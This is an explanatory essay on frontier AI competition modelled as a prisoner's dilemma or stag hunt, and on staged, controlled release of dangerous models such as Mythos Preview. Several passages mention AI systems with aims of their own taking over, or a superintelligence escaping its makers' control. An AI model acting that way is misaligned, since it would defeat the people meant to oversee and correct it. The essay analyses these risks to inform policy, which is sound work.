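# The AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, and early controlled release as a safety strategy

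## The race, the players and the choices about release

Frontier developers are the companies and state programmes that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. Such a developer may discover that a model it has just finished can do something dangerous, such as finding flaws in widely used software and writing code to exploit them. It believes its rivals are some months behind, and it must decide whether to let anyone outside use the model, and if so, whom and when. If it waits, a less careful rival may offer the same capability to anyone before the software's owners have fixed the flaws. But releasing the model may help attackers and prompt rivals to hurry.

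Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, faced this choice in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. It gave about 50 organisations access in April. In June it explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

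By November, people at Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI were arguing over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all, according to Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that neither company had announced a general halt, and OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, a week before.

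### Two linked races

Companies compete for revenue, investment and researchers, and a company that slows down risks losing all three to those that don't. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this point about his employer, Anthropic, in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He argued that if Anthropic announced it was slowing down, its competitors would be delighted, because the news would improve their chance of winning and help them recruit. Karnofsky joined Anthropic that year and his wife is one of its founders, so he has a large financial interest in arguing that the company should keep up.

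States compete for security and standing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, lists what a state might gain by being first to develop AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks: influence over technical standards, new markets, strategic leverage and military advantage. The first-mover advantage is whatever the winner gains beyond what the runner-up gains. A state that fears a rival's military lead has fewer options than a company that loses a commercial race, which can sell itself or find another market.

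The race between companies and the race between governments intensify each other. A government that wants a national lead helps its own companies and obstructs foreign ones. Abraham and colleagues point out that successive US administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions for both purposes. China and the European Union have launched similar measures. Government help lets companies move faster, and their progress gives the rival government a reason to do more for its own companies.

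A company's choice of customers can also shift the balance between countries. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that the large US technology firms that received early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. Mosk concludes that the restricted release creates an asymmetry in software security between firms in different countries. A government whose firms are at a disadvantage has one more reason to want a comparable model of its own, although Mosk measured disclosures by firms and not the reactions of governments.

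### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

Game theory studies situations in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950 and Albert Tucker later named. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray each other.

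In the AI version, two developers, A and B, each choose to hold back and take time for safety work or to race. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each developer from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's rank first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning it is better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice. A developer that stopped racing alone would drop from 2 to 1. Both would prefer to hold back together and get 3 each.

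*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of scenarios for testing how language models behave in such games, gives a more concrete case. A defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons. Her best outcome is to accelerate while the rival respects the limits, which gives her country a decisive edge in the air. Her second-best is mutual restraint, which leaves the two countries in rough military parity. Mutual acceleration is worse because it leads to a costly arms race with a constant risk of misfires. Her worst outcome is to respect the limits while the rival quietly accelerates and comes to dominate the region.

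If both developers come to think hurrying is so dangerous that they would rather share a slow race than win a fast one, ranks 3 and 4 swap.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by holding back if B holds back, but still does best by racing if B races. Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. This kind of coordination game is called a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, and a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase a hare instead. Similarly, each player wants to hold back if it is confident that the other will too.

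Which table fits the AI race depends on how the first-mover advantage compares with the added danger of hurrying, and this comparison is the core of the RAND model. People who look at the same facts can easily disagree about the answer. When Cobben and colleagues had a language model match 604 multi-actor AI risks to six classic games, the average risk fitted three of them. (The instructions told the model to match generously, so the figure probably overstates the ambiguity.)

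Both tables also assume that every player prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, and Karnofsky thinks that assumption is wrong. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that many people in AI either do not believe in the risks or accept them for the chance of an enormous success, and would continue at full speed even if everyone else stopped.

Even where all players want restraint, it may be unstable, because one move toward racing, or the suspicion of one, can make everyone race. Suppose the numbers in the second table are amounts instead of ranks, and *p* is A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. A then expects 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is the better bet only if *p* is above one half. If being left behind is far worse, so that a developer that holds back alone gets −7 instead of 1, the threshold rises to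 0.9. A then has reason to race if it thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that B will, even though A still likes mutual restraint best. If B sees A speed up, or guesses that A has doubts, B has the same reason to race.

Retaliation can also end mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues describe a strategy called the grim trigger, in which both sides hold back until one accelerates, and then both race permanently. The threat may deter cheating, but a false alarm would start the race just as surely as a real breach. Stable restraint, by contrast, would survive small doubts, hidden progress and new entrants.

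### From internal use to open weights

A developer can restrict access to a finished model without withholding it entirely. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access from fully closed to fully open, and described a tension across all of them between concentrating power and mitigating risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. For a dangerous capability, who holds the weights is the most important difference between levels of access. While the weights stay on servers under the developer's control, the developer can refuse further requests, but it cannot take back answers the model has already given.

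Internal use only, one form of withholding, is at the closed end of the range of release options. The developer can restrict its own staff's use of the model, or delete it, but it cannot make employees forget what they already know or stop a rival from building an equivalent. Unreleased models can also still be dangerous. Mills writes that they were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding also lengthens the deployment lag, the time between a developer having a capability and outsiders being able to observe it, which leaves rivals more room for suspicion.

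A developer can go one step further and give selected defenders access. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and its *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The aim was to give defenders a head start, a period in which they have a capability that attackers lack. Anthropic can end a partner's access at any time, but it cannot erase what the partner has learnt. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and anyone who stole a list of them could exploit those not yet repaired.

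Vetted customers are a much larger group, which people can apply to join. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks the identity of people who want to do high-risk security work and has grown to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI can suspend one user, tighten the rules for everyone or close the programme. But somebody could steal or misuse each additional account, and dishonest customers keep whatever they have already obtained. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) examines how the number of users affects a developer's ability to manage risks and intervene.

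In a controlled release, the developer gives selected defenders or vetted customers access to a model, but not to its weights, under safeguards that it can tighten or withdraw. Structured access, an older and broader term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to the researcher Toby Shevlane, covers any controlled interface through which a developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access.

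With general access, any customer can use the model through the developer's servers, usually with stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that blocks requests for help with hacking, in this way on 9 June 2026. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

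The release also showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within a day, and that the decision may not be the developer's own. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the version for Glasswing partners and other approved users. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it objected that the reported way around Fable's safeguards was narrow and revealed nothing that other public models could not find. Withdrawing a model does not remove the code users have written with it, any methods they have found for bypassing its safeguards, or any answers a competitor has saved to train its own model.

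A developer that releases a model's weights openly can no longer cut off access to it. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by training out its safeguards. The developer can take down the download page and keep later versions private, but it cannot recall the copies. Many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or code, which is one reason *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) treats the choice between "open" and "closed" as a false dichotomy. Even so, the open release of a dangerous capability cannot be undone. Releasing the model to a few defenders first leaves the developer free to open it more widely later.

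### The deployment problem

Karnofsky described the general form of this dilemma well before Mythos. In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), he asked what someone about to build extremely powerful, and perhaps dangerous, AI should do, and called this the deployment problem. A developer that moves too fast might cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly might just let someone less cautious cause one. He compared this to a race through a minefield where a single mine could kill all the runners, so a runner's own caution isn't enough to keep it safe.

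Karnofsky was mainly worried about AI systems that develop dangerous aims of their own, while the worry about Mythos Preview was mainly that people would misuse it. In either case, the developer has to weigh the risk of acting against the risk of waiting, and it can't measure either precisely.

His answer was to hold a system back while its safety is in doubt, and then to deploy it with some urgency. Safe systems can help contain dangerous ones, for example by finding and fixing security flaws before dangerous systems exploit them. The plan works only if cautious developers are together powerful enough to contain the incautious ones, so they have to stay near the front of the race even though its speed worries them.

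Karnofsky wrote that, in theory, a developer should deploy a system when the risks of not deploying it are greater than the risks of deploying it. He added that this depends on hard-to-assess facts about the developer's own system and everyone else's, and that developers can easily lean towards believing their own systems are safer. This bias would do the most harm if several developers shared it, because each could sincerely conclude that it was the careful one and should go first.

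People who accept all of this still disagree about what a careful developer should do, because they answer four questions differently. The first is whether mutual restraint is stable. A developer that waits may find that others wait too, or it may only give them the lead. The second is how long a developer can keep a capability to itself before it leaks through theft, disclosure or copying, or a rival reproduces it independently. The case for early release is much weaker if this takes years rather than months. The third is whether early access helps defenders more than attackers, given that defenders still have to repair a flaw after finding it. The fourth is whether a release speeds up the race by showing rivals what is possible and investors what it is worth, or whether rivals would have moved just as fast without it.

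## The case that rivals are locked into racing

If other developers will keep going regardless of what anyone else does, a developer that waits falls behind and gains little safety. Many supporters of fast development start from this premise. They add that the rivals who would take the lead are less careful than they are, and conclude that moving fast is the responsible choice.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the argument to countries in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China, rather than the West, would dominate it, and that Americans should therefore spread the technology through their economy as fast as they could. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the dangers of AI much more seriously, but he too wanted the United States to stay ahead. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that a lead of a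 year or two would give the country far more room to make extremely powerful AI safe than a lead of a month or two, so hurrying early would allow more caution later. The economist Tyler Cowen, who was less concerned with who wins, argued on his blog Marginal Revolution in 2023 that the world could not choose to stand still, because radical change was coming anyway.

President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted the US to keep its lead over China, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. People inside companies reason in the same way. Abraham and colleagues give the example of Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who pushed the company's AI team towards 60-hour weeks because he thought it could not win otherwise.

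### RAND's two-country model

The RAND study by Abraham and colleagues sets out when this reasoning holds. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. One country is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The study uses this term for AI that can replace most human thinking. The first country gets a prize *A*, and the other gets *B* from adopting the technology later.

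If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x* of being first, where *x* is less than one half. And if either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI or a war between great powers. One country's expected payoffs are therefore:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
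|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Country races | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If the rival holds back, racing raises the country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second, so the country's expected gain from racing is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but it also loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the country does better by racing even when the rival holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, the country does better by holding back too, and the game is a coordination game.

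If the rival races, both countries already face the harm *c*, and a country can't avoid any of it by holding back. Racing would raise that country's chance of being first from *x* to 0.5. The gain is again (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but this time racing adds no harm. Racing is therefore always the best reply to racing, however large *c* is.

Abraham and colleagues give no values for these quantities, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain from racing is 0.2 × 80, or 16.

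| One country's payoff | *c* = 10 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 66 | 51 |
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 50 | 35 |
| It holds back alone | 34 | 19 |

At a cost of 10, a country prefers racing alone (66) to mutual restraint (60), and mutual racing (50) to holding back alone (34). Both countries therefore race, and each ends up 10 points worse off than if both had held back. At a cost of 25, racing alone brings only 51, so a country does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above 16/25, or 64 per cent. People who think restraint is hopeless can therefore accept that AI is very dangerous and still have a case.

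The claim that racing is always the best reply to racing assumes that one racing country does as much damage as two, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If the cost were instead 10 when one country races and 30 when both do, mutual racing would give each country a payoff of only 30, less than the 34 it would get by holding back alone. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, in which each player wants to race only if the other holds back. It is hard to say whether a second racer adds much danger. If the main worry is that some developer loses control of its AI, two hurried programmes are probably worse than one.

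Real countries can revise their choices, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat. Repetition does not prevent racing if both countries know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, because there is no future cooperation to protect. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If neither country knows when the game will end and both care enough about the future, the threat of retaliation can keep them at the slower pace.

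AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. Until then, the countries earn interim returns, such as revenue from weaker models. Let *q* be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* a country's interim return when both hold back and *F* its return when it races alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − *q*)/*q*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

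With the invented values and a cost of 10, the square bracket comes to 6. If *q* is 0.9, restraint has to bring in about 0.67 more per round than racing alone. If *q* is 0.5, it has to bring in 6 more. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. It is also unclear why restraint would bring in more at all, since better models usually earn more money. If *F* is above *C*, mutual restraint fails here in every case where the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma.

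The grim trigger strategy of permanent retaliation makes restraint more likely because the extra income from racing alone doesn't last. If AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any one round, restraint can survive as long as countries earn more per round when both hold back than when both race. But a country can only retaliate against acceleration it can detect, and Abraham and colleagues expect mistrust to persist without verification.

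### The number of rivals and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race. It examines how much safety several teams will give up to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

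A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or 1 if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both make this number smaller. The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1:

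| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in all three rows. It does not when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With five teams that know nobody's capability, halving *e* cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

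Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but a team that sees a rival close behind will give up almost all its safety to stay in front. This does not necessarily conflict with the RAND study's recommendation that countries share more information, because the two studies concern different kinds of information. Knowing how capable a rival is can tempt a developer to cut corners, while knowing that a rival is holding back can make it safe to hold back too. In practice it may be hard to reveal one without the other.

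### What a company gains by hurrying

Companies have commercial reasons to move fast that a two-country model leaves out. Gan (2026) tried to measure them in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model has three companies and covers what he calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three, and companies that arrive earlier have a better chance of a commercial prize.

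When the companies race, they spend half their computing power on capability research, get through the takeoff period in 18 months and face a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint value, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 6 per cent. The slower path is safer because safety research has longer to accumulate before each new level of capability.

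To explain the gap, Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole period. Under the common rule, the threshold is 0.25 per cent a month. For a racing company it is about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times as high. Three things make up that figure:

| Reason to hurry | Contribution, per cent a month |
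|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5 |

Discounting is the ordinary preference for getting money sooner. The hazard externality arises because a company that slows down alone bears all the losses from its delay but makes only one of the three programmes safer. It therefore needs three times the safety benefit to justify slowing down, which adds 0.50 to the original 0.25. The contest adds the rest, because each month of delay gives rivals a better chance at the prize. This part comes entirely from rivalry, since nobody's chances would change if all three companies arrived a month later.

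When Gan removes the contest but keeps the other two forces, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if he removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The contest and the externality multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65 per cent.

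These figures are estimates of how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race of this speed, not evidence that it is that strong. Gan assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research, then adjusted the contest's strength until they did. He took the 75 per cent probability from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he starts from 25 per cent instead, the contest's average share drops to 44 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, no contest, however strong, makes the companies choose the assumed pace. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although those don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

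Capability research and risk both increase with the number of companies. With two companies instead of three, each uses 11 per cent of its computing power for capability research and the risk is 53 per cent. With four, each uses 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81 per cent. These results assume that each company keeps its own computing power as others join. If all the companies published their findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research added. But Gan notes that real releases come with delays, that companies keep some research private and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

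He also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six US companies signed on 29 September 2026. He concludes that it would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. If audits led every company to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. The companies would use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. If they spent the same share on safety and also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 per cent.

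One company's restraint helps a little in this model. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. By Gan's formula, the careful company's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in a hundred. The model therefore supports the claim that a company puts itself at a severe disadvantage by slowing down alone. It doesn't support the further claim that slowing down alone makes the world more dangerous, but it could hardly do so, because all three companies start out equally careful.

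### Anthropic's pledge and the governments' replies

From 2023, Anthropic's published policy committed it to pause training or deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic blames a collective action problem in the introduction to this version, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

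PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently said much the same, suggesting that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

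The change was smaller than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, from the second version of the policy onwards, Anthropic could already relax its safeguards if another developer was reaching the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. The pledge had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody expects Anthropic to keep, but they worry that the company is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that competitors will use its example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

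The new policy still promises delays, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

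Anthropic says it would match rivals that held back, as a player would in a coordination game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Its conduct therefore fits the claim that a company won't slow down alone, but it is weaker evidence that companies would refuse to slow down together. (It is also easy to promise restraint on a condition that may never come about.)

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* reported that he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that several of his competitors supported him. President Trump rejected the proposal. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reported on 14 September that he had pushed back against calls for AI safety rules three times in three days. Trump argued that his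 government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Vice President JD Vance was more measured and acknowledged that the technology carried risks.

Trump also called the concerns a hoax, as The Straits Times reported, and said robots were not going to take over the world. His position therefore differs from the one RAND modelled. If *c* is zero, the two countries are no worse off if both race than if both hold back, so there is no dilemma. Karnofsky said many people in AI would race even if everyone else stopped. Someone who holds Trump's view would do the same, and does not need the argument that rivals are locked in.

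David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, rejected the lock-in argument on other grounds. He wrote that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they already had a selfish reason to be cautious, because they could be liable for enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. In the RAND model, a cost that falls only on the country or company that races can end the dilemma. With the invented payoffs and a shared cost of 10, a private liability of more than 16 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. But liability would deter a developer only if it expected courts to make it pay, and no court can collect damages from a company that the catastrophe has destroyed.

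The Chinese government did not welcome the call either. Its foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" could disrupt efforts to govern AI internationally, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. The Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, more bluntly described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and protect American dominance, in a passage quoted by Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Trump feared that a slowdown would let China catch up, while the Global Times thought its purpose was to prevent that. These replies show a great deal of mistrust, but they don't settle whether China would reject limits that bound the United States equally, since nobody had offered it any.

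### From "rivals will race" to "we should race"

Even if a rival is certain to race, joining in is worthwhile only if coming first matters a great deal. With the invented payoffs, the gain from racing was 16. If latecomers can cheaply adopt what the winner has built, so that *B* is 80 instead of 20, the gain falls to 4. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that being second could even be an advantage. They also cite evidence that China may be more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most advanced models. If so, the two countries have partly different goals, and each would lose less by slowing its frontier research than talk of a single race implies.

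Speed must also make a real difference to who wins. Trump says that the United States is ahead of every other country "by a lot", but a country that far ahead could slow down somewhat and probably still finish first, so it has less need to hurry than one with a close rival. Alberto similarly says that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead. Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on this, because a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it.

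Another problem with the moral version of the argument, that a careful developer should race to keep a careless one from winning, is that hurrying makes the careful developer less careful. Suppose its AI would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it took its time and 20 per cent if it hurried, while a careless rival's AI would have a 40 per cent chance. If the careful developer holds back and wins 30 per cent of the time, the overall risk is 31 per cent. If it races and wins half the time, the risk falls only to 30 per cent. If hurrying raised its own risk to 25 per cent instead of 20, racing would increase the overall risk.

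Rivals are trapped only at some levels of danger. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of developers who copy the most successful strategy. In a short race where cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the result depends on the chance of a disastrous setback. Below 33 per cent, developers cut corners and are better off as a group for doing so. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they still cut corners, although they would be better off as a group if all of them were safe. Above 78 per cent, they choose safety without any regulation. Han and colleagues count only the benefits to developers, so including harm to everyone else would widen the range in which regulation is worthwhile.

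The remaining assumption is that the rival would not have slowed down. In the example of the careful developer, suppose the rival was hurrying mainly because it feared being left behind, and its risk would fall from 40 to 20 per cent if both took their time. If each were equally likely to win, the overall risk would be 15 per cent, half the risk when both race. Hidden progress would make such restraint harder to sustain, a result Gan also reports from a model by Fudenberg and Koh. But if a developer treats its rival's speed as fixed when the rival is partly responding to the developer's own speed, it will help create the race it expects. People who see the contest as a trust dilemma think this is already happening.

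## The case that rivals can agree to slow down

A trust dilemma is another name for a stag hunt. People who see the AI race this way accept that a country may have to race if its rival is certain to. But they think racing is a mistake if the rival might hold back, because the dangers of rushing would hurt the winner too. If this view is right, a careful country should put less effort into moving first and more into convincing rivals that it will hold back and checking that they do the same.

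### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI before anyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. The paper takes two premises from the race's supporters. One is that the first state to build superintelligence, AI that is far better than humans at nearly every mental task, would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

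An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it defeats nuclear retaliation and comes too suddenly for the rival to catch up. A rival that foresees such an advantage has good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the other country finishes its project. It might hold off if it didn't understand what was at stake, but advocates of racing assume that it does. Secrecy might also prevent an attack, but a project of this size would be very hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win the race itself, but then the other country couldn't count on winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

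A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI system it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely the country is to lose control, but they point out that a system capable of defeating a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its makers. They add that control is hardest when capabilities jump suddenly, and the argument for racing depends on such a jump. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, and the United States could lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

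Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would much rather hold back together than race. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Even quite unreliable inspections could therefore support an agreement.

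That result depends heavily on setting the value of holding back alone at 0. A government that fears subjection to a rival might set it at −20, and would then need to be about 72 per cent confident that the rival would hold back too. Supporters of racing would probably insist on a similarly low number, since fear of subjection is their main reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman show how the same fear could lead a rational government to gamble with human survival. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. But if an agreement brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent, the United States would be safer not building.

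Arms control is rare even though arms races are expensive, because inspectors who can see enough to confirm that a state is complying can often see enough to threaten its security. Katzke and Futerman take this explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. The problem is worst for technologies that are already used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out a treaty on AI in general. But they expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres, and they think states could keep its computers separate from those that run military systems.

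The distinction looks less clear in 2026 because the companies closest to superintelligence are working towards it with the same kinds of models they sell to businesses. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that inspectors would find a project harder to spot if developers could train a superintelligent system on scattered computers or with far fewer computers.

### What racing costs and what it wins

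*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that the prize for winning the race is real. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) first argues that racing would be too dangerous even if the prize were real, and then questions whether it is.

Supporters of racing often hope that technical research will make AI do what its makers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes, and such research alone would prevent only one of them, a takeover by AI systems with aims of their own. People could still use obedient AI to seize power, or start a war to stop a rival from developing AI. A series of disruptions could overwhelm society, or competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to machines. Preventing these four would take treaties, laws and public debate, which a country cannot speed up at will.

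Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced models to study their dangers and to help with that research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next one arrives. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities also does little good if the developer would lose too much by stopping when the results are bad.

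A country with today's most advanced AI might be able to dominate a rival many steps behind but not one a single step behind. Rivals can narrow the gap by copying the leader's methods, stealing its model or sabotaging its data centres. Very rapid improvement in AI could create a decisive lead, but would also make it harder for the leader to stay in control.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument as two changes to a prisoner's dilemma:

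| One country's payoff | As supporters of racing see it | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

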